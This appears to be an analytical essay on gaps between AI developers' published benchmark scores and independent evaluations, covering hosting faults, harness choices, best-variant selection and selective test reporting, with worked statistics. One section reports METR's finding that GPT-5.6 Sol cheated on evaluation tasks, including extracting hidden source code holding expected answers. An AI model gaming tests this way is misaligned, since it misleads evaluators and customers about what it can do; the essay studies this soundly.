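According to the newsletter, the biggest source of variation in open-weight models' scores was the company hosting the model. Its writers ran the same models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts. Some hosts refused requests because of traffic limits, returned empty answers, or cut answers off earlier than advertised. One didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. The experiment counted errors as wrong answers, which Epoch AI normally avoids in its published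 results.

Hosts did noticeably worse with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the more established Qwen3. These hosting faults are most common soon after a release, which is when evaluators want to publish results, so the first independent score for an open-weight model is more likely to be too low than one from a few months later.

Testers also have to choose how to score missing answers. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3, at its high reasoning setting, returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Counting the other 63 as failures would lower the score to about 30%, but ignoring them would be too generous because o3 tended to answer the easier puzzles. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. OpenAI had a smaller gap when it tested o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, where technical difficulties limited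 it to 477 of the 500 tasks.

A test's grading can also change while its name stays the same. A simple program can check multiple-choice answers, but many tests use a second language model as the grader, and the choice of grader can noticeably affect the score. OpenAI warns in its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 that the new scores are generally not comparable with those in older system cards, because its graders, datasets and other details have changed.

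Most of these faults lower the score. Truncated answers and missing tools can't raise it, though a bug that exposes the answers can. Developers also know their model better than outsiders do and have good reason to investigate a score that looks too low. We should therefore expect a moderately positive reporting gap even if everyone involved is honest.

### o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known gap is between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3 on FrontierMath. In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated o3, then its strongest reasoning model, and announced that it had solved just over 25% of the problems. According to Fortune (2025), earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI then tested it and got a score closer to 10%, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*.

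The 15-point gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's is too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI may have used 180 problems, and Epoch AI used 290. At those sizes, the standard errors of the two scores are about 3.2 and 1.8 points, so the standard error of the gap is about 3.7 points. The gap is about four times that size.

The o3 that OpenAI released was also a different model from the preview it had shown in December, as the company confirmed to ARC Prize. The released model was tuned for chat and had less computing time for each answer. It also scored lower in ARC Prize's own tests. The preview had scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with limited computing and 88% with much more, while the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. Some of that drop may be because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

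The set-up had probably changed as well. Epoch AI says in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it was not involved in OpenAI's tests and that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing time, or different problems.

Nobody outside OpenAI can divide the 15 points between these causes, but the set-up alone may be enough to produce a gap of this size on FrontierMath. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, compares two results for a smaller model, o3-mini, at high reasoning effort. OpenAI reported over 32% when it prompted the model to use a Python tool, and Epoch AI got 11% with its own harness. This gap is larger than the one for o3, and there was no widely reported switch of models to explain it, although the problems may again have differed.

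According to an article carried by BusinessGhana, the results OpenAI published in December also included a lower figure, which matched what Epoch AI later found. So this evidence doesn't show that the December claim was false, but most people heard only the higher headline figure.

The two scores measure different things. The 25% is for an internal model with the best elicitation OpenAI chose to give it. The 10% is for the released model in an ordinary harness, which is closer to what a customer would get and gives a rough minimum for what that model could do with better elicitation. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician had said the institute could not vouch for OpenAI's figure until it had run its own test. The April test didn't settle whether that figure was accurate, because it used a different model.

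### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize got two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and published them on the same day. The benchmark consists of simple games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes that it decides to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compresses a long conversation when space runs out. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

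| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. When effort is the same, Astra scores higher with the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness, by 36 points at max effort and 80 points at low. Effort hardly changes the score with the Provider Adapter, and Astra does better there with no extra reasoning than at max effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

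A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticized the official harness for discarding a model's private reasoning after every move and deleting the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see what it had done recently but not why, so it had to work out the game again each time. Changing both settings raised the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran that test itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra support the basic point.

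ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it allows consistent comparison between companies, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with it. ARC Prize now reports both scores for models on its leaderboard. That seems to me the right policy, because each score is useful to some readers.

 

OpenAI's launch announcement gave the 99.9% score that ARC Prize had measured, so the reporting gap is zero, but the figure could still mislead readers. Many news reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did this, and also reports that OpenAI changed several other scores in the announcement after publishing it. With both models on the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, an improvement of 55 points. The other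 37 points of the apparent 92-point jump came from the change of harness.

Other companies' models may gain as much from a change of harness. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Astra's lead under the Standard harness is therefore weak evidence about which model would do best if each had a harness that suited it.

Both of Astra's scores describe the model that OpenAI was releasing, not an internal successor. The 99.9% is the better estimate of capability on this test because it comes from competent elicitation. It is probably also closer to the product's performance, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. The 62.7% measures Astra under a restriction that most users don't face, and is mainly useful for comparing Astra with other models.

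### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In the third case, one set of test runs produced three estimates. METR (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a suite of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

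METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. Counting those attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

An invented example shows why the scoring rule can matter so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds without cheating in three, fails without cheating in four, and cheats in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% (three out of seven) if those attempts are left out, and 60% if they count as successes. The 50% time horizon is therefore below 16 hours under the first two rules and above it under the third. If the suite has few tasks longer than that, the third estimate is poorly constrained and could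 reach hundreds of hours.

The scoring rule also changes how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a score of 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

All three estimates describe the model in METR's harness, not the product or a later internal model. The 11.3 hours is the most relevant to a customer, who gains nothing from a task the model only appears to have done, but it may understate capability because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly. The 71 hours leaves out attempts in which the model cheated. It would be a fair estimate if the model cheated on easy and hard tasks alike, but too high if it cheated more on tasks it couldn't otherwise do. The figure of over 270 hours mostly reflects what the grading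 software will accept. The problem also occurs outside METR's tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compared scores with and without an exposed shortcut in five cases, and the shortcut inflated the score substantially in every one.

METR doesn't regard any of its three figures as robust. It suspects that the wording of the prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so another evaluator using the same tasks could get different numbers. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research work. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

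OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, because the evaluation involved confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidentiality. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

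## How much does publishing only the best variant inflate a score?

Developers often finish training with several variants of a model and choose one to release. Even when they measure every score honestly, publishing the score of the variant that tested highest will tend to overstate its ability, because luck helps put a variant on top and won't carry over to new questions.

An independent run on the same test questions may not reveal the inflation. The published variant scored best partly because those questions happened to suit it, and they will still suit it when an outsider runs the test. The reporting gap can therefore be zero even though the score is too high. Detecting this inflation requires testing the variant on new questions.

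### Why the highest of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests N variants that are all equally able. On average, the highest score exceeds their true ability by

inflation = σ × √(1 − ρ) × e_N

Here σ is the standard error of a single score, and ρ is the correlation between the variants' chance errors. The last factor, e_N, is the average highest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.0 for 27.

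The earlier example of an 85% score on GPQA Diamond had a standard error of about 2.5 points. If ten variants have independent errors, publishing the best score inflates it by 2.5 × 1.54 ≈ 3.8 points. That is larger than any of the eight gaps Epoch AI found between published and independent scores on that test.

Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the errors in their scores are rarely independent. If the test happens to suit the whole family, every score rises together, and the developer gains nothing from that shared luck by picking the best variant. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the inflation falls to 2.5 × √0.1 × 1.54 ≈ 1.2 points.

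| Variants tested | Inflation at ρ = 0 | At ρ = 0.5 | At ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 27 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of variants. Going from 10 variants to 100 multiplies it by only 1.6, while lowering the correlation between their scores from 0.9 to 0 multiplies it by 3.2. An outsider would often learn more about the inflation from the correlation than from the exact number of variants.

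### When one variant really is better

Variants usually differ somewhat in ability, so the top scorer also tends to be a better model. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true abilities, and let s = σ√(1 − ρ) be the standard deviation of the noise they don't share. On average, the top score exceeds the family's average ability by √(τ² + s²) × e_N, of which a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) comes from higher true ability and the rest from luck.

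If τ and s are both 2.5 points and there are ten variants, the winning score is about 5.4 points above the family average. Half of that is real improvement and the other half, 2.7 points, is inflation. The inflation is less than the 3.8 points for equally able variants because real differences now help determine which variant scores highest.

A developer does nothing wrong by testing ten variants and releasing the best, and customers get a better model. The published score is inflated because it is the same score the developer used to choose the winner. If the developer retested the winner on fresh questions and published that result instead, the score would still reflect the real improvement but not the luck that helped the variant win.

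### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators convert the votes into an Arena Score with the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles IRT but compares each model with another model instead of a task. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, ignoring ties.

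The best-documented case of private testing is in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025). The researchers combined several sources covering about 2 million of these contests, 243 models and 42 developers. They found that the operators let some developers test several variants privately without having to publish all the results. In the run-up to the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten and Amazon seven over the three months the researchers monitored.

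To identify the variants, the researchers ran a script that collected 5,864 contests and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. This method is fallible, since some of the operators' own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT. But private testing itself isn't in dispute. The operators confirmed that they had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, according to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Outsiders don't know the private scores, so they can't tell whether Meta released the best-scoring variant or how much the choice raised its score.

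Many of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had several models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer contests than proprietary ones. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their calculations, but it doesn't invalidate the evidence of the 27 variants.

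### Two live experiments

Singh and colleagues also submitted their own variants in March 2025. In one experiment they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

The whole 17-point difference is due to chance. If the published error ranges are the usual 95% ones, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so a gap of this size isn't surprising. A developer that published only the higher score would report a score 8.5 points above the average of the two.

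In the other experiment they entered two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which suggests a real difference. Luck may account for some of the gap, but the experiment can't show how much.

### How large could the gain be?

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from testing more variants but report two different results. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from twenty. The operators objected to the 100-point figure and said they were working with the researchers on amendments, so it may be left over from an earlier draft.

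LMArena's operators also objected to the simulation itself, saying in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the numbers in the original plot are "unrelated to Chatbot Arena". *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting their position, argues that the simulation took the highest of several random draws, so the assumed spread of the draws determined the result. The note's own simulation of up to 50 identical submissions found negligible differences.

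The formula above shows that the objection about spread is correct. A gain of 50 points from twenty variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 points from ten requires about 65. Chance explains little of either spread, because the standard error of an Arena Score is about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues calculate that with that standard error, publishing the best of 50 identical variants would inflate the score by about 18 points. Their approximation is slightly high, and the exact expected maximum gives about 14.

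Their calculation for 50 unequal variants assumes that true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and gives an uplift of about 56 points. Using the exact expected maximum gives about 47 points, of which roughly 43 come from picking a variant that really does better with Arena voters and only about 4 from luck. They call the whole uplift bias, which seems misleading to me if the company releases that variant.

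Publishing only the best variant is still unfair to competitors. A developer that privately tests 27 variants can enter its best against a rival's only one, and in another simulation this let a weaker family of models outrank a stronger one. The operators are right that luck alone gives a small advantage, but their test used identical variants, so it left out the larger gain, which comes from choosing among variants that differ in quality.

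A model can also do better with Arena voters without being more capable. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena contests. The versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a fixed rival on Arena-style prompts, judged by another language model. Their scores on MMLU, an academic test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so training on more Arena data didn't improve them. Private variants matter here too, because each one collects more user prompts for its developer.

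### What the operators changed and what they refused

The operators' first defence was that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this doesn't address the main problem, because a company could still test dozens of variants and release only the one with the highest score.

How much inflation remains in the published score depends on which votes count towards it. If 3,000 votes helped to choose the variant and another 9,000 arrive after release, counting all votes equally leaves a quarter of the original inflation, while counting only the later votes leaves none. The real advantage of choosing from more variants remains in both cases.

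Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every private score and to limit the number of variants, suggesting three at a time. According to TechCrunch, the operators rejected these suggestions and said that it "makes no sense" to show scores for pre-release models. The Decoder reported that they said they were reviewing other recommendations, including a fairer way of choosing which models users see. In December 2024, after questions from Cohere, the operators had promised to show models at consistent rates, but the researchers say they continued to observe differences.

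The two sides also argued about how much of the leaderboard consisted of open models. The operators put the share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of putting it at 8.8%. Most of that difference comes from how "open" is defined. The current version of the study attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to open-weight ones, or 38.6% in total.

### Llama 4 Maverick

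In early April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, but users found it worse than they expected from its rank. The version on the leaderboard was a variant "optimized for conversationality", different from the one they could use.

This is a different problem from a lucky score. The Arena result may have accurately measured the variant Meta submitted, but it gave little information about the released product. More votes would have made the measurement more precise but no more relevant to users.

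Meta executive Ahmad Al-Dahle publicly attributed the difficulty of reproducing Meta's results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Faulty hosting lowers scores for new open-weight models, so this could explain some failed replications, but it can't explain why the leaderboard variant differed from the released one.

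Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun was a senior insider, but he was leaving to start his own company and was critical of Meta's direction. In the published quotations, he doesn't specify which variant Meta used for which test.

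If his account is right, the practice would inflate a score table more than choosing one variant for the whole table would. Suppose a developer has ten equally able variants and six benchmarks, all with independent errors of 2.5 points. Choosing the variant with the best average inflates that average by 2.5/√6 × 1.54 ≈ 1.6 points. Choosing the best variant separately for each benchmark inflates every score by about 3.8 points and produces a table that combines scores from different variants, so it doesn't describe any single model.

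An outsider can check for this by running the released model on every benchmark in the table. Epoch AI ran Maverick on GPQA Diamond and got a score 2.8 points below Meta's. A gap that small could be due to chance, so this one comparison neither confirms nor refutes LeCun's account.

### How many hidden tries could a lead survive?

An outsider doesn't know how many variants were tested or how correlated they were, unless that information leaks or a leaderboard reveals private tests. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead ask how many hidden tries a published lead could survive.

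They start by supposing that none of the developer's k variants is truly better than a particular rival. The case most likely to produce a misleading lead is the one in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival, so they calculate the chance of a large lead in that case. With scores scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the best variant leads by more than m is

Pr(M > m) = E_G[ 1 − Φ( (m − G) / √(1 − ρ_w) )^k ]

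M is the lead, and ρ_w is the correlation between variants. Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. G is the luck that all the variants' leads share. This includes the rival's luck, because every lead is measured against the same rival score. G has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b, where ρ_b is the correlation between a variant and the rival.

For a fixed value of G, the Φ term is the chance that one variant's lead stays below m. Raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k leads do, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one exceeds m. E_G averages the result over G.

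If the answer is 5% or less, the lead survives k tries. Repeating the calculation for different correlations gives a sensitivity curve, which shows the largest k the lead survives at each assumed minimum correlation, not how many variants the developer tested. For example, a value of 17 at 0.56 means the lead would survive up to 17 hidden variants if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56.

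Yang and Chen use 27 variants as a reference because of the Meta case. With ρ_b = 0.5, the lead has to exceed these thresholds:

| Assumption | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| One variant, no selection | 1.64 | 1 |
| 27 variants, correlation at least 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |
| 27 variants, at least 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 27 variants, at least 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
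| 27 variants, at least 0.42 | 2.77 | 19 |
| 27 variants, any correlation | 2.90 | 27 |

The last row uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error allowance by the number of tries. If scores have a standard error of 2.5 points and ρ_b = 0.5, the lead also has a standard error of 2.5 points. A model tested alone would then need to lead by about 4.1 points, and the best of 27 variants with a correlation of at least 0.56 would need to lead by about 6.7.

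### Which correlation to use

The correlation between variants has to be calculated from the same score used to rank them. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. The correlation between variants was about 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but only 0.46 when they used the average of the two benchmark scores.

The difference arises because GSM8K and MMLU count equally in the average, but GSM8K has only 1,319 questions to MMLU's 14,042, so it is much noisier and accounts for 91% of the variance. The variants' errors were also much less alike on GSM8K. Using 0.90 in the inflation formula when the right value is 0.46 would give less than half the correct estimate.

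The correlation of 0.46 assumes that another version of MMLU would have different questions on the same subjects. If the subjects could change too, the correlation rises to 0.92, because variants of one model tend to be strong and weak in the same subjects. Both figures are valid, so an evaluator has to decide whether to treat the choice of subjects as chance before calculating the inflation.

On Chatbot Arena, Yang and Chen found correlations close to zero between models from the same company. Different users judge each model's contests, so chance affects the models' scores mostly independently. Private testing on the Arena is therefore close to the ρ = 0 column of the inflation table, where choosing the best of many variants inflates the score most.

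### Most leads are too small to begin with

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open-weight models by their average score on six benchmarks. They examined 394 claims that a model was better than the next-ranked model from a different organisation. They found that 391 of these claims lacked statistical support even before they allowed for hidden variants. The median lead was just 0.17 standard errors.

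For this leaderboard, ordinary sampling error is a bigger problem than hidden selection. The higher-ranked models may still be better, but the scores can't establish that. The share of unsupported claims would be lower on a leaderboard with fewer models and larger gaps, so it doesn't apply directly to comparisons between a few leading companies.

Three claims passed the ordinary test. The third-placed model's lead fails once there are three or more hidden variants. The second-placed model and its rival are so closely correlated that the formula doesn't apply at the assumed correlation of 0.56, although the lead does pass the Bonferroni correction for 27 variants. The first-placed model's lead is 2.61 standard errors, and whether it survives depends on the assumptions:

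| Assumed minimum correlation | Tries survived, taking other inputs as exact | Tries survived, allowing for error in them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

If the developer tested 27 variants, this lead is convincing only if the correlation between them is at least 0.69 under the simpler calculation, or 0.85 under the stricter one. In twelve public families of related models, the least similar pair had a correlation of 0.57. Three families of 20 purpose-built variants had minimum correlations of 0.42 to 0.45. These figures make the top claim look doubtful if the developer tested 27 variants, but it could be sound if the developer tested five. A leading company's private variants may be more or less alike than these models.

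The formula itself seems reliable. When Yang and Chen repeatedly resampled the questions for the twelve public families and chose a new winner each time, the formula never understated the chance of a misleading lead. A further 18 comparisons used purpose-built variants whose scores were noisier or steadier than the rival's. The formula understated the chance in one of these, and an adjusted version corrected the error.

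The method is hard to use in practice because it needs question-by-question results for both models, and most developers publish only totals. It also doesn't correct for a company searching through several rivals or benchmarks for a favourable comparison. If a lead passes, we can conclude that at least one of the developer's variants is better than the rival, but not necessarily that the released one is.

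The method's main limitation is that it can't estimate how many variants a developer tried, so whether a lead passes or fails isn't evidence of how much hidden testing took place. Public records don't show how many variants developers tested in private either. Organisations on the Open LLM Leaderboard made an average of six submissions each, and 3.2% made at least 27, but these counts cover only public submissions.

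Even a truthful count of variants might not be enough, because the calculation assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any scores. A developer that uses each result to build the next variant is gradually fitting its model to the test, which the formula doesn't cover. Yang and Chen therefore suggest that leaderboard operators ask for a record of how the developer fixed the set, as well as the number of variants in it.

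## What happens when the developer chooses which tests to report?

Every model is better at some things than others, so a developer can mislead readers by publishing accurate scores for its model's strengths and leaving out the rest. This can happen even when luck plays no part in the scores, whereas choosing the best of several variants produces a score that is partly due to luck.

A recent example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. CAISI found that, according to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

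### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of tests

CAISI used nine benchmarks from five subject areas, and says it committed to them in advance and did not pick tests by their results. It counts two of them as held-out. One is PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

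| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Three mathematics contests, average | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (programming) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber-security) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
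| CAISI's overall estimate | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

On CAISI's scale, a model rated 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a task. By these estimates, if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

A faulty set-up could have lowered V4 Pro's scores, so CAISI checked that it could reproduce a published result. It measured 90% on GPQA Diamond, and the developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 90.1%. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from which tests CAISI and the developer counted.

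Some of the gap between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's doesn't come from the choice of tests. SWE-bench Verified is the only other test in both sets, and DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro while CAISI reported 74%. Opus 4.6 fell much less, from 80.8% in DeepSeek's table to 79% in CAISI's. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, harness and limit on computing. Whatever the reason, V4 Pro dropped about five points more than Opus 4.6 when the set-up changed.

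DeepSeek's table doesn't look like crude cherry-picking. V4 Pro loses to Opus 4.6 on 13 of the 21 tests that have scores for both. DeepSeek also listed 67.9% for Terminal-Bench, although V4 Pro scored about 72% on a verified subset of that test. CAISI was also slightly selective. Its chart of tests missing from DeepSeek's report shows only those on which V4 Pro lags, although V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests. The overall estimate of 800 does include those results.

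Still, a table of correct scores can mislead by a lot. In CAISI's results, the nine score differences between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 have a standard deviation of about 9 points. Suppose a developer's model matches a rival on average over 20 tests, and the differences have the same standard deviation. If the developer publishes only the ten most favourable results, its model will seem to lead by about 7 points. Longer tests would hardly reduce this lead, because most of it comes from real differences in what the models are good at.

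DeepSeek's next table gave a similar impression. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported 74.2% for a smaller model on the programming test Deep-SWE, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 74.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%. In the same table, the model is nearly 20 points behind Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Depending on the row, a reader could conclude that the model matches Opus 5 or that it is well behind.

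### GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, in June 2026 and placed its programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall capability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

CAISI again reproduced the developer's GPQA Diamond score, along with its score on a 2026 mathematics contest. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 scored about the same on GPQA Diamond, at 91.4% and 90.9%. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% to Opus 4.8's 60.7%, a gap of about three standard errors. It also trailed on SWE-bench Verified, by 75.3% to 87.1%. SWE-bench Verified is public, so in this case the doubt about the developer's claim doesn't depend on private test questions.

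CAISI did agree with part of Z.ai's claim. It thought GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for programming when it came out.

### Is CAISI's suite a fair check?

One objection is that nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench to find out whether some of its tasks are faulty or its grading is unfair. Private tests can contain errors, and Epoch AI found them in about 40% of FrontierMath's problems. One row of DeepSeek's table has the same weakness, since the rating for competitive programming comes from an internal collection of 114 problems.

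Another is CAISI's equal weighting of subject areas, which gives a lot of weight to the only cyber-security test and the only abstract-reasoning test. Averaging the scores under different rules shows roughly how much this matters. Simple averages are acceptable because both models have a score on every test, although V4 Pro's cyber-security score is an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

| Tests counted | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Gap |
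|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, each subject area equal | 71 | 63 | 8 |
| The same without PortBench | 73 | 66 | 7 |
| All nine, each test equal | 77 | 72 | 5 |
| Without PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, each test equal | 87 | 88 | −1 |

PortBench alone makes little difference, but the whole gap comes from three tests that carry half the weight under CAISI's rule. Without them, the two models are level. Someone who doesn't care about abstract puzzles or cyber-security could reasonably conclude that V4 Pro is much less than eight months behind the frontier.

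CAISI's standard harness may also suit some models better than others. On SWE-bench Verified, it seems to lower V4 Pro's score by about five points relative to Opus 4.6's. If the effect were similar on PortBench, about 11 points of the 16-point gap there would remain. CAISI did use the developers' recommended settings for the open-weight models, and it ran them on its own servers, which avoids the faults of outside hosts. It also gave GLM-5.2 a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it.

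For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI also helped the American models by switching off the system-level safeguards on Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. This is right for measuring capability, but ordinary customers get the safeguards, so on cyber-security tasks the gap between the products may be smaller than the gap between the models.

CAISI may also have a conflict of interest, because it belongs to the US government and is assessing its country's main rivals. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argues that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that Artificial Analysis's index shows a roughly constant gap between American and Chinese models while CAISI's shows a widening one. The title of NIST's announcement of an earlier round of tests, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and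 Risks*, is consistent with that suspicion.

However, CAISI also published results that favour V4 Pro, reporting that the model cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI chose as a reference. Other evaluators also find a lag, though often a shorter one. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK AI Security Institute put V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. The two institutes have since worked together on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), but Britain is an American ally, so its agreement only partly addresses the worry about politics.

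Evaluators with no government behind them provide better evidence. In the earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models lagged by 8–10 months on private tests, nearly twice their lag on public ones. The eight private benchmarks came from organisations such as Epoch AI, METR and ARC Prize, and from individual enthusiasts. Neither CAISI's politics nor its harness can explain this longer lag, and the eight-month lag CAISI reported for V4 Pro is at the low end of the private range.

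However, the private and public benchmarks also differ in subject. All three reasoning tests in that comparison were private, so a weakness in reasoning could explain part of the longer lag. The evaluators' choice of tests may also introduce some bias. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that when Artificial Analysis changed its index in autumn 2026, Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added tests. It also cites Mozilla's estimate of a three-to-six-month lag for open-weight models and Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

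Eight months is therefore a defensible figure for V4 Pro on CAISI's mix of skills, but somewhat high for open-weight models in general. CAISI's suite is still a better guide than DeepSeek's table to how the model will perform on unfamiliar work, because the suite includes tasks that DeepSeek couldn't have prepared for.

### Why a model does worse on held-out tests

When a model scores lower on a held-out test than on the tests its developer reported, people usually suspect contamination, meaning that the model saw the reported tests' questions during training. The developer could also have trained the model on thousands of tasks in the same style without showing it a real question. Or the held-out test may measure a different skill that the model lacks.

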